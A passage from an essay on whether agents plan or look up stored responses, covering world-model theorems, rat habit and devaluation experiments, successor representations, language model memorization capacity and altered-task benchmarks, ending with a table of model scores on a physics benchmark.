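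The bound depends on what counts as a table. The post requires a table to represent every input as well as every output, but a builder could leave the inputs out. If the robot's rows are in a fixed order, a row's position identifies its history, and the row needs only two bits for the action. The whole table then fits into about 370 gigabytes, much less than the bound allows, but most people would still call it a lookup table. A commenter on the post raised the related case of a table that scrambles each input before looking it up, and suggested that the number of different outputs would give a more reliable bound.

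The bound also doesn't apply to programs that combine calculation with lookup. For example, a program could square the last digit of any whole number by calculating the digit and then looking up its square in a table of ten rows. It would be right for every whole number, and the table would never need more rows, however many numbers were tested. The post's author counts this as calculating the function, because the step that finds the last digit captures something important about the function. Another commenter replied that nearly all real programs mix calculation with lookup, and that anyone who wants to predict a program needs to know which algorithm it uses.

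The commenter's point matters for goals because a short program may still do no planning. One instruction can replace the charger robot's eight rows: take the first open corridor on the list "north, middle, south", and wait if none is open. With 40 corridors, the table would have over a trillion rows, but the list would have only 40 items. An observer who counted correct answers would rightly conclude that the robot wasn't using a table. But the robot has no map and doesn't predict where any corridor leads, since whoever wrote the list had already compared the corridors.

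A short rule can cover many situations without predicting the outcome of any action. For example, someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus could follow the rule "Take the bus if it's raining, unless the bus is very late." *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) uses the same decision to argue that a lookup table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays and goals. That is correct, but the paper also infers that a system that chooses well across so many cases must contain a structure that predicts the outcome of each action, and must keep modeling the world as it acts. This doesn't follow, because the system could use a short rule instead.

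Adlam and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that stored answers are of little use for a new goal. Like the eight-row table, the list "north, middle, south" would have to be rewritten for the loading bay. A system that can accept many different goals therefore seems to need more than a list for each.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices determine a world model. A world model here is an approximation of the probabilities with which each action leads from one state of the world to another.

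The theorem makes the following assumptions about the world:

- It has a finite number of states and at least two available actions.
- The chance of moving to a given state depends only on the present state and action, and never changes.
- Some series of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent can see which state the world is in.

The agent is a fixed, deterministic rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine these in a required order or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine by a series of steps or find an engineer and alert her. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest required series.

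The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. Here δ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how badly it may do. If p is the true probability that some action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate p̂ with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

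The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. Even an agent that often fails gives an accurate estimate if it meets the condition for deep enough goals.

An observer can find the estimate by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose the charger robot's building has a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes, a figure the observer doesn't know. She gives the robot the goal of pressing a green or red button, then pushing the door ten times. If it presses green, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot commits itself when it presses a button.

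| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | green |

The observer raises k one step at a time until the robot switches from red to green. A perfect robot switches at k = 7. The algorithm subtracts a half and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695. A less reliable robot might switch too early or too late, which is why δ appears in the bound. The observer doesn't have to look inside the robot or even watch it push the door. She can recover a model of the whole world by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

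The result is different for an agent whose goals concern only what happens immediately after its first action. Richens and colleagues proved that we can learn nothing about the size of any transition probability from such an agent, even a perfect one. To have the best chance of opening the door at once, the robot only has to pick the action that works more often. It would push whether pushing worked seven times in ten or seven times in a thousand, as long as kicking worked less often. The actual probabilities affect its choices only when its goals have several steps.

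They also tested the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering and recovered a model from each agent's choices. For goals with a maximum depth setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. These agents already had explicit world models and planned with them, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model from choices alone, but doesn't test whether agents built in other ways contain one.

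*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random as long as δ is below one half. At one half, it could flip a coin for every bet and reveal nothing. The agent also doesn't have to see the whole state of the world, provided its goals still refer to the real states. If every state looked the same and the goals referred only to appearances, an agent could be perfect without its choices depending on the transition probabilities.

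### What the theorem implies for a table

The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works, so it also applies to a lookup table. Suppose someone runs a perfect planner on every goal up to a certain depth, with every history up to a certain length, and stores its answers in a table. A finite table can't wait forever for something to happen "eventually", but a long enough one would succeed nearly as often as the planner. If the observer offered it the same bets about the door, she would find one row with red for k = 6 and another with green for k = 7, and would again estimate 0.65.

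No row contains the door's probability of opening, and the search for a matching row doesn't use it. The table encodes a world model, but the lookup doesn't use that model to select an action. An observer who knows the goals can work out the map from the rows, just as the engineer who has a map can work out the table's destination from them.

Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Adlam and colleagues go further than the proof when they cite it as evidence that a neural network trained in a structured world must in effect be using a causal model. The theorem still helps people who think breadth is enough for wanting, because it shows that an agent with breadth across goals must also have information about the world. People who think wanting requires online computation can accept the theorem and reply that an agent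 may have this information without using it.

Size matters again here because the number of possible goals is enormous. A world with only two states and two actions has four state-action combinations, which form 2⁴ = 16 sets. Pairing each set with one of three possible timings gives 48 simple goals, and so 48³ = 110,592 series of three. A complex goal can include any selection of these series as alternatives, so there are 2¹¹⁰⁵⁹² ways to write one, a number with more than 33,000 digits. A table with a separate row for each would be far larger than Block's. An agent of any realistic size that handled all these goals would have to exploit what they have in common.

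But the proof needs only a few of them. For each probability, it uses about as many bets as there are pushes, and Cifuentes shows that goals with two alternatives are enough. A world of 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to estimate. With 100 bets for each, 200,000 rows would store all the opening choices. A system with only these rows would press the right button every time but then be unable to do anything about the door. It wouldn't meet the theorem's assumptions, which require it to achieve its goals, but an observer who looked only at the buttons wouldn't notice.

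The bets also have little to do with getting around obstacles. Cifuentes points out that, after the first choice, an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. There is no deadline, so it will reach the door eventually. The bets test whether the agent's choices reflect the odds. Romeo might well misjudge the odds of seven openings in ten pushes and still climb a wall easily. An animal can be flexible in James's sense without meeting the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't show that every flexible creature has an accurate world model.

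### From behavior to structure

A stronger result would show that some kinds of behavior require planning, not just information that a planner could use. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair, who researches the foundations of agency, sets out what such a result might look like. He asks under what conditions agent-like behavior implies agent-like structure. Garrabrant's conjecture allows the structure to be in a system's history, but Altair wants to know when it must be in the system itself. He provisionally describes the structure much as Garrabrant does, as a world model, a planning module and a representation of the system's values.

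Altair imagines running every possible policy in every environment of some large class and discarding the policies that perform badly. Lookup tables would remain, since any successful policy has a table that matches it. He therefore discards every policy whose description exceeds a certain length. A table grows exponentially with time, while a compressed version of the same behavior may stay short. But the limit can't be too strict, or it would exclude agents too. He hopes to show that the remaining policies must have more agent structure as the test gets longer and the required performance gets higher.

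The conjecture is still imprecise because Altair hasn't defined several of its terms, including the amount of agent structure. He also says he would be equally excited by a disproof. He gives an example of how it could fail if the environments were too simple. A robot can reach the exit of any maze without loops by keeping to the left-hand wall, a very short rule that involves no planning. It is not yet known whether more varied environments would exclude all rules of this kind.

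*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, proves a small part of what Altair is looking for. It considers a series of environments, each containing the previous one plus new states. A policy's score in each environment is the sum of its chances of success over all starting states and goals. The post calls a policy more robust if its score grows faster as the environments get bigger. A high score in any one environment reveals little, because a large enough table can get arbitrarily close to the best possible score there.

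The tables in this proof are partial, with a single default action. A finite table can list only finitely many starting states and goals. For all the others, it takes the default action at every step. As the environments grow, these cases come to dominate, so the table's score can't grow faster than that of a policy that always takes the default action. So a policy that is more robust than every one-action policy can't be a lookup table.

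The post then describes what a more robust policy must contain, assuming that it runs on a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine moves between states as it reads its input one symbol at a time, and its final state determines its action. If the machine isn't equivalent to a table, at least two actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. Some of those inputs have more symbols than the machine has states, so the machine must return to an earlier state while reading them. It must therefore have at least two separate loops, one for each of these actions.

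The loops mean that the machine treats many inputs alike because they share a pattern. The proof derives this fact about the machine's structure from its behavior and one assumption about the kind of machine it is. But even a machine that takes one action when its input ends in 0 and another when it ends in 1 has two loops. The post acknowledges that having two loops is far from being an agent. A robot that follows the left-hand wall could solve larger and larger mazes, which no single repeated action could do, without having a map or predicting where a turn would lead.

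## How do experimenters tell a stored response from an action chosen for its outcome?

Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. A goal-directed action depends on what the person expects to result from it and whether she wants that result, while a habit is a response to a familiar cue, whatever the result. The same movement can be either one. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) gives the example of flicking the light switch on entering a dark room, which someone may do because she wants light to read by or may do automatically.

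To tell whether a rat is producing a stored response or an action chosen for its outcome, psychologists change the value of the outcome. If the rat chose the action for its outcome, it should stop as soon as it no longer wants the outcome. Psychologists can't tell by counting correct responses, as they could with a program of known length, because nobody knows how many responses a rat can store.

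### Outcome devaluation

In the standard experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then gives it pellets without letting it press, and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick, so it comes to dislike the pellets. Finally, the experimenter stops the lever from delivering pellets and counts how often the rat presses it. Control rats get the same training but keep their taste for the pellets.

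The experimenter turns off the food because a rat that still earned pellets might taste one, find it disgusting and press less from then on, which would show only that it can learn from a bad result. Without pellets, the illness can reduce pressing only if the rat combines two things it has already learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are bad. All the rats gradually stop pressing when no food comes, so the experimenter compares the sick rats with the controls.

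Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found such a difference in 1981. Their rats had earned 50 pellets at one press each and another 50 at an average of nine presses each. The rats that had been sick pressed less than the controls. These rats had never received a pellet they disliked after pressing the lever, so a bad experience with pressing could not explain why they pressed less.

More training can remove the effect. In 1982, Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500. The illness reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second. When pressing earned pellets again, the rats that had been made ill pressed less than the controls in both groups. The heavily trained rats had therefore learned to dislike the pellets but had kept pressing.

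Adams also tried to find out what it was about the extra training that mattered. Nelson reports the following results.

| Training | Pellets earned by pressing | Did the illness reduce pressing? |
|---|---|---|
| One press per pellet | 100 | yes |
| One press per pellet | 500 | no |
| 50 at one press each, then 50 at about nine, over two days | 100 | yes |
| The same, over ten days | 100 | no |
| 50 at one press each, then 50 at about ten in one session | 100 | yes |
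| 50 at one press each, then nine sessions at about ten | 500 | no |
| 50 at one press each, nine sessions of free pellets with no lever, then 50 at about ten | 100 | no |

The number of presses can't be the whole explanation. The rats trained over two days pressed about as often as the rats that earned 500 pellets at one press each, but only the two-day group was sensitive to the illness. The last row suggests that long exposure to the pellets contributes to habits, even when the rat isn't pressing for them.

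A habit can also vary with circumstances. *Stimulus control of habits* describes a study of rats with two levers, in which each cue signaled a different lever to press. After the experimenters made the reward pellets unpleasant, the rats still pressed the right lever for each cue, and as much as the controls did. Their behavior was like a lookup table with one row per cue. Changing only the cues would not have revealed that the rats took no account of the pellets' value, because their actions would have suited the cue every time.

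The amount of training is a poor guide to whether a response has become a habit. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that about 360 rewarded presses can create a habit when rats press freely for long periods. In another procedure, presses earned pellets only during a 30-second tone, and rats were still sensitive to devaluation after about 1,054 rewarded presses. Half of those tones brought no pellet. A habit did form when every tone brought at least one. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable.

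A habit also doesn't erase what the animal knows. Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross trained rats until devaluation no longer affected their pressing, then temporarily inactivated part of the frontal cortex. The rats became sensitive to devaluation again, so they must still have known what the lever produced. A rat that fails the test may therefore still be able to choose actions for their outcomes, because the test shows only what controlled its pressing on that occasion.

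### Contingency degradation

Experimenters can also change whether the action produces the outcome while keeping the outcome's value the same, which is called contingency degradation. In 1998, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for pellets until each rat had earned either 120 or 360 from each lever. The experimenters then began delivering sugar solution about every 30 seconds, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats with less training learned to press that lever less than the other, while those with more training pressed both equally.

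This is a weaker test of whether an animal works out what to do, because the animal experiences the new arrangement during the test. An animal that only strengthens or weakens responses according to their results could eventually pass. Failing is more informative, since it shows that the response persists even when the animal could learn that it does harm.

### Why people are harder to test

Psychologists have had trouble producing the same shift in people. In a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, participants pressed keys for two kinds of food and then ate one kind until they no longer wanted it. They then pressed less for that food if they had trained for one day, but kept pressing if they had trained for three. Three later studies failed to reproduce this result. One of them, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), reported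 five failed attempts to induce habits.

Contingency degradation has also failed to detect habits in people. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, trained people to press keys for coins. Pressing paid 60% of the time and waiting paid nothing. In the test, pressing still paid 60% of the time, but waiting paid 90% of the time. In their first experiment, 50 students practiced one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in six. During the test, the rate of the heavily practiced response fell from 0.90 to 0.38 presses per second, and the other fell from 0.88 to 0.36. The extra practice made no difference, and two more experiments led to the same conclusion.

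A participant who keeps pressing for food after eating her fill may want it for later rather than be acting from habit. To avoid this problem, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, used money instead of food. They trained 107 students for one or three days, then changed one of the rewards into a loss. The amount of training had no effect, and most participants responded according to the new values. Those who kept pressing for the loss were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. Continued pressing is therefore evidence of a stored response only if the person has stopped wanting the outcome.

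Time pressure reveals stored responses better than extra training does. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people fell back on a practiced response when they had to answer very quickly, but chose according to the outcome when they had longer to prepare. So a person may have both a stored response and a way of working out a better one, and which one they use may depend on the time available.

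### Cached values and search

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains the rat results by two ways of estimating what an action is worth. In caching, the animal stores a single number for each action in each situation. The number summarizes how much reward has tended to follow, but not what the reward was. In tree search, the animal uses a world model to work out where each action would lead and what that result is worth now. Researchers call control by cached values "model-free" and control by search "model-based".

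Three states are enough to show the difference. The rat starts at the lever. Pressing leads to a pellet in the tray, and going to the tray leads to a pellet eaten. A pellet the rat likes is worth 1 and one it dislikes is worth 0. Suppose that each time the rat takes an action, its cached value Q moves halfway toward a target:

Q(new) = Q(old) + ½ × (target − Q(old)).

The target is the action's immediate reward plus the cached value of the next action. Pressing brings no immediate reward, so its target is the cached value of going to the tray. Long training brings both values close to 1. The table shows what happens when the experimenter devalues the pellets and then lets the rat earn them again.

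| Moment | Cached value of pressing | Cached value of going to the tray | Value of pressing found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the illness | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After earning one disliked pellet | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After earning two | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After earning three | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

The rat doesn't press the lever or go to the tray during the illness, so neither cached value changes. Even the first pellet it earns afterward doesn't lower the value of pressing, because the tray still has a cached value of 1 when the rat presses. The lower value reaches the lever one step at a time. A rat that searches needs no new presses, because it looks ahead from the lever to the tray to the eaten pellet and finds that the pellet is now worth nothing.

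Daw and colleagues propose that the brain estimates an action's value both by searching ahead and by looking up a cached value, and relies on whichever estimate is more certain. Search makes better use of limited experience, so its estimate is more certain early in training. But each extra step of search adds some error, and looking up a cached value doesn't. After long training, the brain therefore relies on the cached value for pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food.

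This also predicts when habits shouldn't form. Going to the tray is only one step from the food, so search should keep control of it. In one experiment, overtrained rats' visits to the tray did remain sensitive to devaluation, although the effect was statistically clear only after the researchers pooled several groups. Search should also keep control for longer when a rat has two actions and two kinds of food, because it has less experience with each. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats trained with more than one response and reward stayed sensitive to devaluation despite extended training.

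### A stored prediction that passes the test

An agent can pass the devaluation test without searching. The successor representation stores, for each state, how much time the agent can expect to spend in every later state. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines it as

M(s, s′) = the expected sum of γᵗ over every time t at which the agent is in state s′, starting from state s.

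Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later visits count for less. If R(s′) is the reward at each state, the agent gets the value of its present state by multiplying and adding:

V(s) = M(s, s₁)R(s₁) + M(s, s₂)R(s₂) + ...

For the trained rat at the lever, the stored entry includes one predicted visit to the tray, which is worth 0, and one to the eaten pellet, which is worth 1. If we ignore the discount, the value is 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Once the pellet is worth 0, the value becomes 1 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 0, and the rat stops pressing. It doesn't have to work through the steps between the lever and the pellet, because its stored prediction links them directly.

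This method's weakness appears when the route changes. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task that would reveal it. Participants learn two sequences of three pictures: A–B–C, followed by a reward of 10 points, and D–E–F, followed by 1 point. In the next stage, they see only the later parts of the sequences, starting from B or E, and something has changed. Then they choose whether to start from A or D.

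One condition swaps the rewards, so that C gives 1 and F gives 10. The other swaps the third pictures, so that B leads to F, which still gives 1, and E leads to C, which still gives 10. In both conditions the right choice is D.

An agent with cached values chooses A in both conditions, because it hasn't started from A or D since the change. An agent that searches chooses D in both. An agent with a successor representation correctly chooses D in the first condition, because it has stored that A leads to C and the reward at C is now only 1. In the second condition it wrongly chooses A, because its stored prediction for A still includes C, where the reward is 10.

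*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports two behavioral studies in which people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences, as the successor representation predicts. A pure cache would adapt badly to both changes, and a perfect planner would adapt well to both. The result doesn't fully exclude planning, because a planner that learned new rewards faster than new routes could show a similar difference. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner among its rival explanations.

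The difference between storing and computing is therefore one of degree, because systems can store different parts of the solution and work out the rest when they act.

| What the system stores | What it works out when it acts | Adapts at once to a changed reward | Adapts at once to a changed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A response for each cue | nothing | no | no |
| A value for each action | which value is highest | no | no |
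| Expected later states | what those states are worth now | yes | no |
| The next state after each action | where a series of actions leads, and its worth | yes | yes |

The first row of this table assumes that the cues don't include the change itself. If they do, the system may have a stored response to it.

### A row for the illness

A complete table could control a mechanical rat. One row might cover a history in which the rat earned 500 pellets, ate some, fell sick and then saw the lever again, and the action in that row would be to leave the lever alone. Another row would cover the same history without the illness, and its action would be to press. If someone filled the table by copying a planner's choices, the mechanical rat would pass the devaluation test, the omission test with the sugar solution and both versions of the picture task without working anything out.

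So a devaluation test, like Shah's reversed tic-tac-toe rule, can distinguish a lookup table from a planner only when the table has no suitable entry for the change. The test works on real rats because a store of rewarded presses has no entry for a lever whose food has since become disgusting. An experimenter who knows an animal's history can be fairly sure that the entry is missing, unless evolution has supplied it.

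Testing many devaluations gives stronger evidence than testing one. Suppose 20 levers each produce a different food, and the experimenter can spoil any selection of the foods. A table with a separate row for each selection would need 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, while a planner needs only 20 links from levers to foods and 20 current values. Suitable responses to random selections would therefore be strong evidence against such a table, as with Shieber's randomly chosen remarks. But the successor representation is just as compact, so to rule it out the experimenter would also have to change the routes from levers to foods.

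### Devaluation and language models

A language model, unlike a rat, may give the expected result because its training text describes habits and these experiments. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology*, designed a devaluation test with this problem in mind, but they have not run it.

In one design, an agent earns rewards for responding to cues. One copy gets brief training and an identical copy gets long training. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it no longer has value, and tests both copies without feedback. A third copy gets no training and only reads a description of the training history. If it behaves like the trained copies, reading alone could have produced the result.

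Schulz and Scheuber think behavior would still reveal little, because an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways. An agent that keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a poor record of which response earns what, or an overly strong link from cue to response. They propose silencing the link inside the network. If the agent then becomes sensitive to the outcome, the link was overriding what the agent already knew. This resembles the experiment in which Coutureau and Killcross inactivated part of the rats' cortex, but researchers can do it only if they can identify the link.

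Other researchers have varied the value of an outcome without training a response first. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven language models pairs of prompts for the same task, such as an essay or a translation. The prompts differed only in what would follow if the work succeeded, for example how many lives of a certain kind would be saved. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome compared the results. The models did not reliably do better work for the outcomes they preferred, a finding the paper's subtitle calls a "utility-behavior gap". This loosely resembles a rat pressing equally hard for good and bad pellets, but the models had never earned these outcomes by writing essays, and may have written each one to satisfy the user.

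Experiments in which a familiar action stops working are closer to contingency degradation. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but in a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. A failed attempt with the key looks the same in both cases. If the lock changes in 5% of games, the best policy is to switch to the hammer after the key fails twice.

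Before reinforcement learning, the models put 22% of their probability on the hammer after one failure and 56% after two, much like the player whose games they had learned from. Reinforcement learning changed these figures to 10% and 77%, so the models became more likely to persist when that worked and to switch when it didn't. But when the training games showed the timely switch in no more than 1 in 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it with the original amount of training. Reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer, because it kept rewarding the key.

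In successful runs, the model usually learned to switch tools on all nine tested obstacles at about the same time. In one run, a model learned to switch on an obstacle where it had never tried the alternative tool during reinforcement learning, so it can't have been recalling a rewarded switch for that obstacle. But a single stored rule, "if the usual tool keeps failing, try the other one", would produce the same behavior without any search. The experiment can't distinguish this rule from search, because the models saw each failure and the goal of leaving the room never lost its value.

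*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, a 2026 proposal for testing agents that use software tools, applies a similar change to more realistic work. An agent has many tools that do the same job, and which of them work changes without warning partway through. Here too the agent can learn from failed calls, so switching tools would show flexibility but not whether the agent had predicted that the new tool would work.

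Engineers sometimes install stored routines on purpose, which lets us see how they fail. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) describes agents that turn plans they use often into fixed routines, with a guard that decides when a routine applies. The routines cut the text the agents generated per request by 14% to 56%. The guard wrongly started a routine on 2.6% of ordinary requests and on 26% of requests close to the boundary of what a routine could handle. These errors were silent, because the agent skipped the reasoning in which it might have noticed the mismatch, and it repeated the same error whenever the same request came again. Someone who tested such an agent only on ordinary requests would rarely see the difference between following a routine and working out what to do.

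## When a language model improvises, is it retrieving something it learned?

Suppose a language model is testing a program that won't start. The error message shows that another process is already using port 8080, one of the numbered channels through which programs communicate. The model types a command that stops the other process, and the program starts. The model seems to have got round an obstacle. Because the same error and fix appear on a great many web pages, a skeptic would say that the model is only retrieving what it learned. That claim could mean at least three things, with very different consequences.

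### Whole answers, templates and routines

The model may recall a whole answer. If this command often followed this message in its training text, the model only has to continue the text in the usual way.

A language model may improvise by filling in a template. Suppose the message names port 5173, which the model has never seen in such a message. If it has learned the fix as a pattern with a gap for the port number, it can put 5173 in the gap, so one template covers every port.

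The model may instead combine routines in a new order. Suppose the process using the port is a backup that nobody should interrupt. The model identifies the process, starts its own program on a different port, and edits the settings of a second program that was configured to connect to the first on port 8080. Each step is common, but perhaps nobody has taken them in this order before.

| What the model does | What it has stored | What it still has to settle | What would defeat it |
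|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls a whole answer | the answer | which answer matches | any change that makes the old answer wrong |
| Fills in a template | a pattern with gaps | what goes in each gap | a change to the pattern itself |
| Combines routines | many short routines | which to use, and in what order | a step for which it has no routine |

A model has almost nothing to work out when it recalls a whole answer, but it may have a great deal to work out when it combines routines, depending on how it chooses them. It might pick each routine because that routine usually follows the last one, or it might pick them because it has worked out that together they would get the program running. The second case would be online means-end computation, even though the model had learned every routine beforehand. When Papineau planned his haircut, he already knew how to walk and where the Camden Town barber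 was, but he worked out how to combine the two that morning.

### How much a model can store

No language model has a stored answer for every prompt, for the same reason that no machine could hold Block's table of conversations. Researchers have measured how much these models can store.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Random strings have no pattern, so a model can predict one only if it has stored something about it. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each string carries 704 bits. The researchers then calculated how many bits it would take to write down the strings with the trained model's help. A token takes fewer bits when the model gives it a high probability, so the total reduction in bits measures how much the model has stored.

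As the researchers added strings, the amount the network stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored at most about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 of the 2⁷⁰⁴ (about 10²¹²) possible strings.

Morris and colleagues mention a much larger model, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or about one bit for every 520 tokens. That is too little to store most of that text, let alone an answer to everything a user might type.

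The exact rate depends on the setting. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024) put it at 2 bits per weight for facts, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in a task with random labels. The random-string experiments also used models with at most 20 million weights, far fewer than commercial models have. But the argument doesn't depend on a precise figure. Even a model with 100 trillion weights and 100 bits in each would hold 10¹⁶ bits, far less than 10²¹².

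Limited capacity also affects how models learn. When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, the models began to do better on new passages only once the training text exceeded their capacity. One explanation is that when a model can no longer store each passage separately, it has to store what the passages have in common.

This makes recall harder to recognize. Morris and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of a training passage to see whether they would reproduce the rest. Models with very small training sets always did. Models with large ones completed passages they had never seen about as often as passages from their training. A model can therefore produce a passage word for word without having memorized it, just as it might produce the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ by multiplying. However, the researchers had carefully removed duplicates from the training text. A model has many more chances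 to memorize a passage that appears on thousands of web pages.

A model can still store a large repertoire within this limit. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. If each routine took 10,000 bits, the model could store 1.4 million of them. No observer knows that many routines, so an observer could easily mistake a memorized one for an invention.

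### Cunningham's lookup table theory

If models depend on such a repertoire, they should do well on tasks it covers thoroughly and badly on tasks it covers sparsely. Tom Cunningham turns this into a general theory in a short, unfinished draft, *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026). He proposes that a language model can do a task "if and only if" it has trained on "sufficiently similar" ones. He argues that models have seen far more examples than any person but generalize less well from them.

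The theory separates a task's difficulty from its rarity. Cunningham's example is "chmess", chess with slightly changed rules. Chmess need not be harder than chess, but hardly anyone has written about it. He expects a typical person to be only somewhat better at chess than at chmess, but a typical model to be far better at chess than at chmess. Rarity should therefore predict failure better for models than for people.

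A model can still manage a rare task that splits into common ones. Few people have ever asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each half of the request is common. Cunningham uses the same idea to explain why long tasks should be harder for models, since a task with more parts is more likely to include a rare one. Suppose 2% of parts are too rare for a model to handle. A task with 10 parts then has an 82% chance of containing none of them, and a task with 100 parts has a 13% chance.

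The theory's weakness is the phrase "sufficiently similar". Whenever a model solves a rare task, a defender can reply that the task must be made up of common ones. That is true of every task if the parts are small enough, since even the most original proof consists of small, familiar steps. The "if and only if" claim is therefore empty unless someone can measure similarity before seeing how the model performs.

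The comparison between models and people is easier to test. A researcher could measure how difficult each task is by how long people take to do it, and how rare it is by how often similar tasks appear in training text. She could then check which measure better predicts models' failures and which better predicts people's.

The theory's name is also misleading, because a system that splits a new request into parts and handles each in turn does more than a lookup table. It has a repertoire and some way of combining the items in it, but the theory doesn't specify how it combines them.

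### Familiar tasks with something changed

Researchers have tested similar ideas since 2023 by taking a task that models do well and changing one thing about it.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested models on familiar tasks with changed rules. The models had to add numbers in base 9, where 27 + 62 makes 100 instead of 89, and judge chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places. The researchers used simpler questions to check that the models had understood the new rules. GPT-4 and the other models generally did better than chance, so they were not just reciting, but they did much worse than under the usual rules. This is what Cunningham would predict. The drop in performance is weaker evidence that the models lacked the general skill, since most people who can add in base 10 would also struggle at first in base 9.

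A second test changed only the wording of Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues disguised the puzzle by giving the actions unrelated names such as "attack" and "feast". This makes no difference to a planning program, because the rules are logically the same. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary puzzles but fewer than 5% of the disguised ones. In September 2024, the same group found that OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, still depended on familiar words but much less, solving 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones.

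Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested for templates in *GSM-Symbolic*. They generated new versions of school arithmetic problems with different names and numbers, which lowered most models' scores slightly. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered them more. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185, apparently because a number after "but" usually calls for subtraction and their template included no check on whether the number was relevant.

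Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when someone alters a far harder task. It contains 50 unpublished physics research problems, each with an answer that a computer can check. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Contributors often made a problem by changing a calculation from one of their own papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. For example, one published calculation concerned a black hole in five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem asked for the result in four dimensions.

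The researchers ran each agent once with web search and once without. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it use tools such as a programming environment.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
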